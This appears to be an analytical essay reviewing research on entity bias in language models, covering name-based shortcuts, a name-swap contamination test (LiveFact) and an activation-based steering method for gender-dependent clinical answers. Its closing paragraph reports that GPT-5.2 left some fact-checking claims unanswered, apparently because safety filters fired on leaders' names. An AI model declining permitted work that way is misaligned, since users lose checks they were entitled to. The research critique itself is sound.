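Elbouanani and colleagues conclude that bias grows with model size, but their formula measures how consistently a model ranks the names. It standardises the scores separately for each model, language and prompt, so a higher average means that the ranking changes less from one sentence to the next. A model that always ranks Sweden above Syria by a tenth of a percentage point would show more bias on this measure than one whose predictions vary randomly by ten points. Testing whether names change the answers of larger models more would require comparing the raw probabilities.

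The direction of the bias hardly changed with the language of the prompt. Prompts in Russian and Chinese also favoured Western countries, and Russia and China scored lower in their own languages than in English.

Instruction tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests, reportedly lowered the average size of the scores from 0.432 to 0.346. But the paper gives the same two figures for how much the scores vary between languages, so at least one of these results is probably a misprint.

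### What the examples in a prompt can add

The examples in the audit's prompts used "X" instead of names, so the models can't have learned a link between a name and a label from them. Adding the examples still raised the average size of the scores by about a quarter. It also made the models more accurate (for politicians, with numbers as labels, F1 rose from 0.697 to 0.774), so better performance on a task evidently doesn't guarantee less regular treatment of names.

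Using real names in the examples could create a new link between a name and a label. Suppose a developer includes two real stories about the senator and two fake ones about the mayor. The names then separate the labels perfectly, and the model cannot tell from four examples that the developer meant something else. Song and colleagues review evidence that models pick up many such cues from examples, including single words, writing style and the difference between cities and countries. A model also tends to repeat the label that appears most often in the examples.

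This kind of shortcut is much easier to remove than one in a training set. The developer can show each politician once with each label, or replace the names with "X", as the audit did. Neither change affects what the model learned about the senator in pretraining.

Song and colleagues also report that larger models are often more prone to both kinds of shortcuts. One explanation is that they are better at learning whatever pattern the examples contain. That evidence dates from 2024 or earlier. The audit found a similar effect of size in models released up to April 2025, though it is unclear what its scores measure.

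### Replacing real names with fictional ones

The audit's sentences are short and leave out everything specific to the entity. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) swapped names in a more realistic task, checking claims about recent news. Its November 2025 set has 4,392 claims about 737 events, divided almost equally into real, fake and ambiguous. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the claims and the researchers checked them. The model being tested receives each claim with a short description of the people and places involved and the titles of web pages about the event. The list of titles ends three days before the event, on the day of the event, or three days after it.

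For the second version of the data, a language model replaced the names of all people, organisations and places with invented ones. "Trump" might become "Wannetta" in the claim, the description and the titles. A model that relies only on the evidence it receives should give the same answers to both versions.

Xu and colleagues designed the swap to detect contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test answers in training. To check that it works, they trained three models on the test claims and their answers. The table shows accuracy with the titles from up to three days after the event.

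| Model | Real names | Fictional names | Real names, trained on answers | Fictional names, trained on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 77.0% | 71.4% | 99.9% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.8% | 63.9% | 99.5% | 83.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.2% | 48.5% | 96.5% | 82.7% |

(The first figure for Qwen3-4B comes from the paper's main results, because the comparison of real and fictional names repeats another model's scores in that row.)

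The contaminated models lost 14 to 16 points, and the original models lost 1 to 6. Even Qwen3-30B's loss of nearly 6 points is hard to attribute to entity bias. Each event has about six claims, and if the mix of labels is similar across events, a rule such as "Trump means real" would not help on this test. Real names can also help legitimately, because a model that knows who someone is can better judge whether a claim about that person fits the evidence.

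The share of answers that change when the names change would be a more direct measure. Xu and colleagues report 1.5% for Qwen3-30B, but that can't be right, because accuracy fell by 5.6 points, which requires at least 5.6% of the answers to change.

Another result suggests bias more strongly. With titles from three days before the event, 84% of the claims were unverifiable, so the correct answer for those was "ambiguous". Scored this way, Qwen3-30B got 64.6% with real names and 81.6% with fictional ones. It seems to have answered "real" or "fake" more often when it recognised the people involved. The other two models' scores changed by less than 2 points, so the effect may be specific to Qwen3-30B.

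### Instructions and anonymous names

The simplest remedy is to remove the name. When Elbouanani and colleagues replaced every entity with "X", average performance did not change significantly. This is to be expected, since the sentences could be classified without the name and most names did little harm in that test. Removing the name should help mainly with outliers such as North Korea. On real news it could reduce accuracy, as the fictional names did for Qwen3-30B. Defining a placeholder by several similar entities is meant to avoid this loss, but the results for that method come from a 2022 version of GPT-3.5.

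A developer could also leave the name in place and tell the model to ignore it, but none of these studies tested that exact instruction. The closest evidence concerns gender. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. Each summary appeared once with a prompt for a male patient and once with a prompt for a female patient. The answer differed in 25.1% of cases on average, from 9.7% for gout to 53.5% for hypertension.

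Three changes to the prompt all broke more correct answers than they fixed wrong ones.

| Method | Errors fixed | Correct answers broken | Net gain in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use clinical findings only | 12.9% | 2.8% | −126 |
| Instruction to be objective and neutral | 20.5% | 3.6% | −83 |
| Instruction to reason step by step | 35.7% | 47.5% | −6,206 |
| Trajectory-Guided Steering | 17.7% | 1.3% | +201 |

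These rates imply about 2,200 wrong answers and 14,700 correct ones, so to avoid lowering accuracy, a method has to fix nearly 7% of the errors for every 1% of correct answers it breaks. The result for step-by-step reasoning may partly reflect the format of the replies, because the researchers counted any reply that matched none of the options as wrong. In the LiveFact tests, Kimi-K2-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length, averaged 2% when its replies were limited to 128 tokens and 55% when the limit was 1,024.

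### Trajectory-Guided Steering

Trajectory-Guided Steering (TGS) needs no training and no knowledge of the spurious cue. It uses the model's internal activations to select which answers to correct, but the correction changes only the final scores of the two possible answers.

1. The model processes the prompt without replying. At every layer, TGS converts the vector of the last token into logits, as the model normally does only after the last layer, and records the margin m = logit(Yes) − logit(No).
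2. TGS chooses an early layer, shortly before the model first settles on an answer, and compares its margin mₑ with the margin mₗ at the last layer.
3. If the two margins have opposite signs, TGS leaves the answer alone. If they agree and the size of the margin has grown by more than a threshold τ, it sets a correction c = mₑ, which reinforces the preference. If they agree on "Yes" without enough growth, it sets c = −mₑ, which opposes it. It leaves a "No" without enough growth alone.
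4. While the model generates its reply, TGS adds αc to the logit for "Yes" and subtracts αc from the logit for "No", so the margin changes by 2αc.

The main experiments used α = 0.5 and τ = 0.5. Suppose the margin is 1.0 at the early layer and 0.6 at the last. Both margins correspond to "Yes", but the last is smaller, so c is −1.0 and the margin drops to −0.4, which changes the answer to "No". If the last margin had been 2.5, the correction would have raised it to 3.5.

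Sakib and colleagues found that in most of the errors with a growing margin, the layers favored the correct answer but the model then generated a different one. This could happen if, for example, the reply starts with some other word. Part of the gain from reinforcing the layers' preference may therefore come from making the reply match it, which has little to do with gender. The main comparison omits the obvious alternative of using the last layer's preference as the answer.

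There is some evidence that TGS acts on the cue. It fixed 19.8% of the errors that depended on the patient's stated gender, but only 4.9% of those that occurred with both genders. An equal push towards the correct answer fixed 13.7% and 14.8% respectively, so the gender-dependent errors were not just easier to fix. The share of summaries whose answer depended on gender fell from 25.1% to 21.5% overall and from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension, but it rose by more than 3 percentage points for two other diseases.

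Choosing which answers to correct is essential. When the researchers applied the correction to every summary, it made 6.4% of the correct "Yes" answers wrong, up from 0.1%. Two methods that add a learned direction to the model's activations had net gains of only 3 and 19 answers, compared with 146 for TGS on the same summaries.

TGS also produced a net gain with Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. Another task was to detect drug use from notes about a patient's social history, where mentions of alcohol or smoking caused Llama to make errors. TGS cut the share of answers that depended on those mentions from 31.7% to 16.8%.

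Accuracy on the discharge summaries improved by only about 1.2 points overall, and gender still changed the answer for one summary in five. Sakib and colleagues did not test names. The procedure is not specific to gender, so a developer could try it on "real" and "fake", but this requires access to the model's layers, which most commercial models don't provide.

### Which models these results cover

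The audit's sixteen models all have openly available weights and between 7 and 72 billion parameters. They belong to the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Mistral and Aya families, and their makers released them between December 2023 and April 2025. LiveFact adds results with fictional names for only three models, two from Qwen3 and one from Llama 3. Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026), in *Unequal Verdicts*, included a closed model, GPT-4.1 Mini, but varied the gender in a speaker's job title instead of the name.

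None of these studies tested a model released in 2026. Results on BERT and GPT-2 can't be assumed to apply to such models, because those classifiers learned to link names with classes from labelled examples, and it is not known whether larger prompted models have attention heads that process names in the same way.

Xu and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, both from late 2025, but only with real names. GPT-5.2's errors suggest that entity bias in newer models could take a different form. Of 1,390 fake claims that the evidence available on the day contradicted, it labelled only 3 as real, but it called 147 ambiguous and gave no answer to 83. Xu and colleagues attribute one of these missing answers to safety filters triggered by sensitive terms, such as the names of political leaders or conflict zones. If they are right, a leader's name could determine whether a claim gets checked at all.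 Running GPT-5.2 on the version with fictional names would test this.
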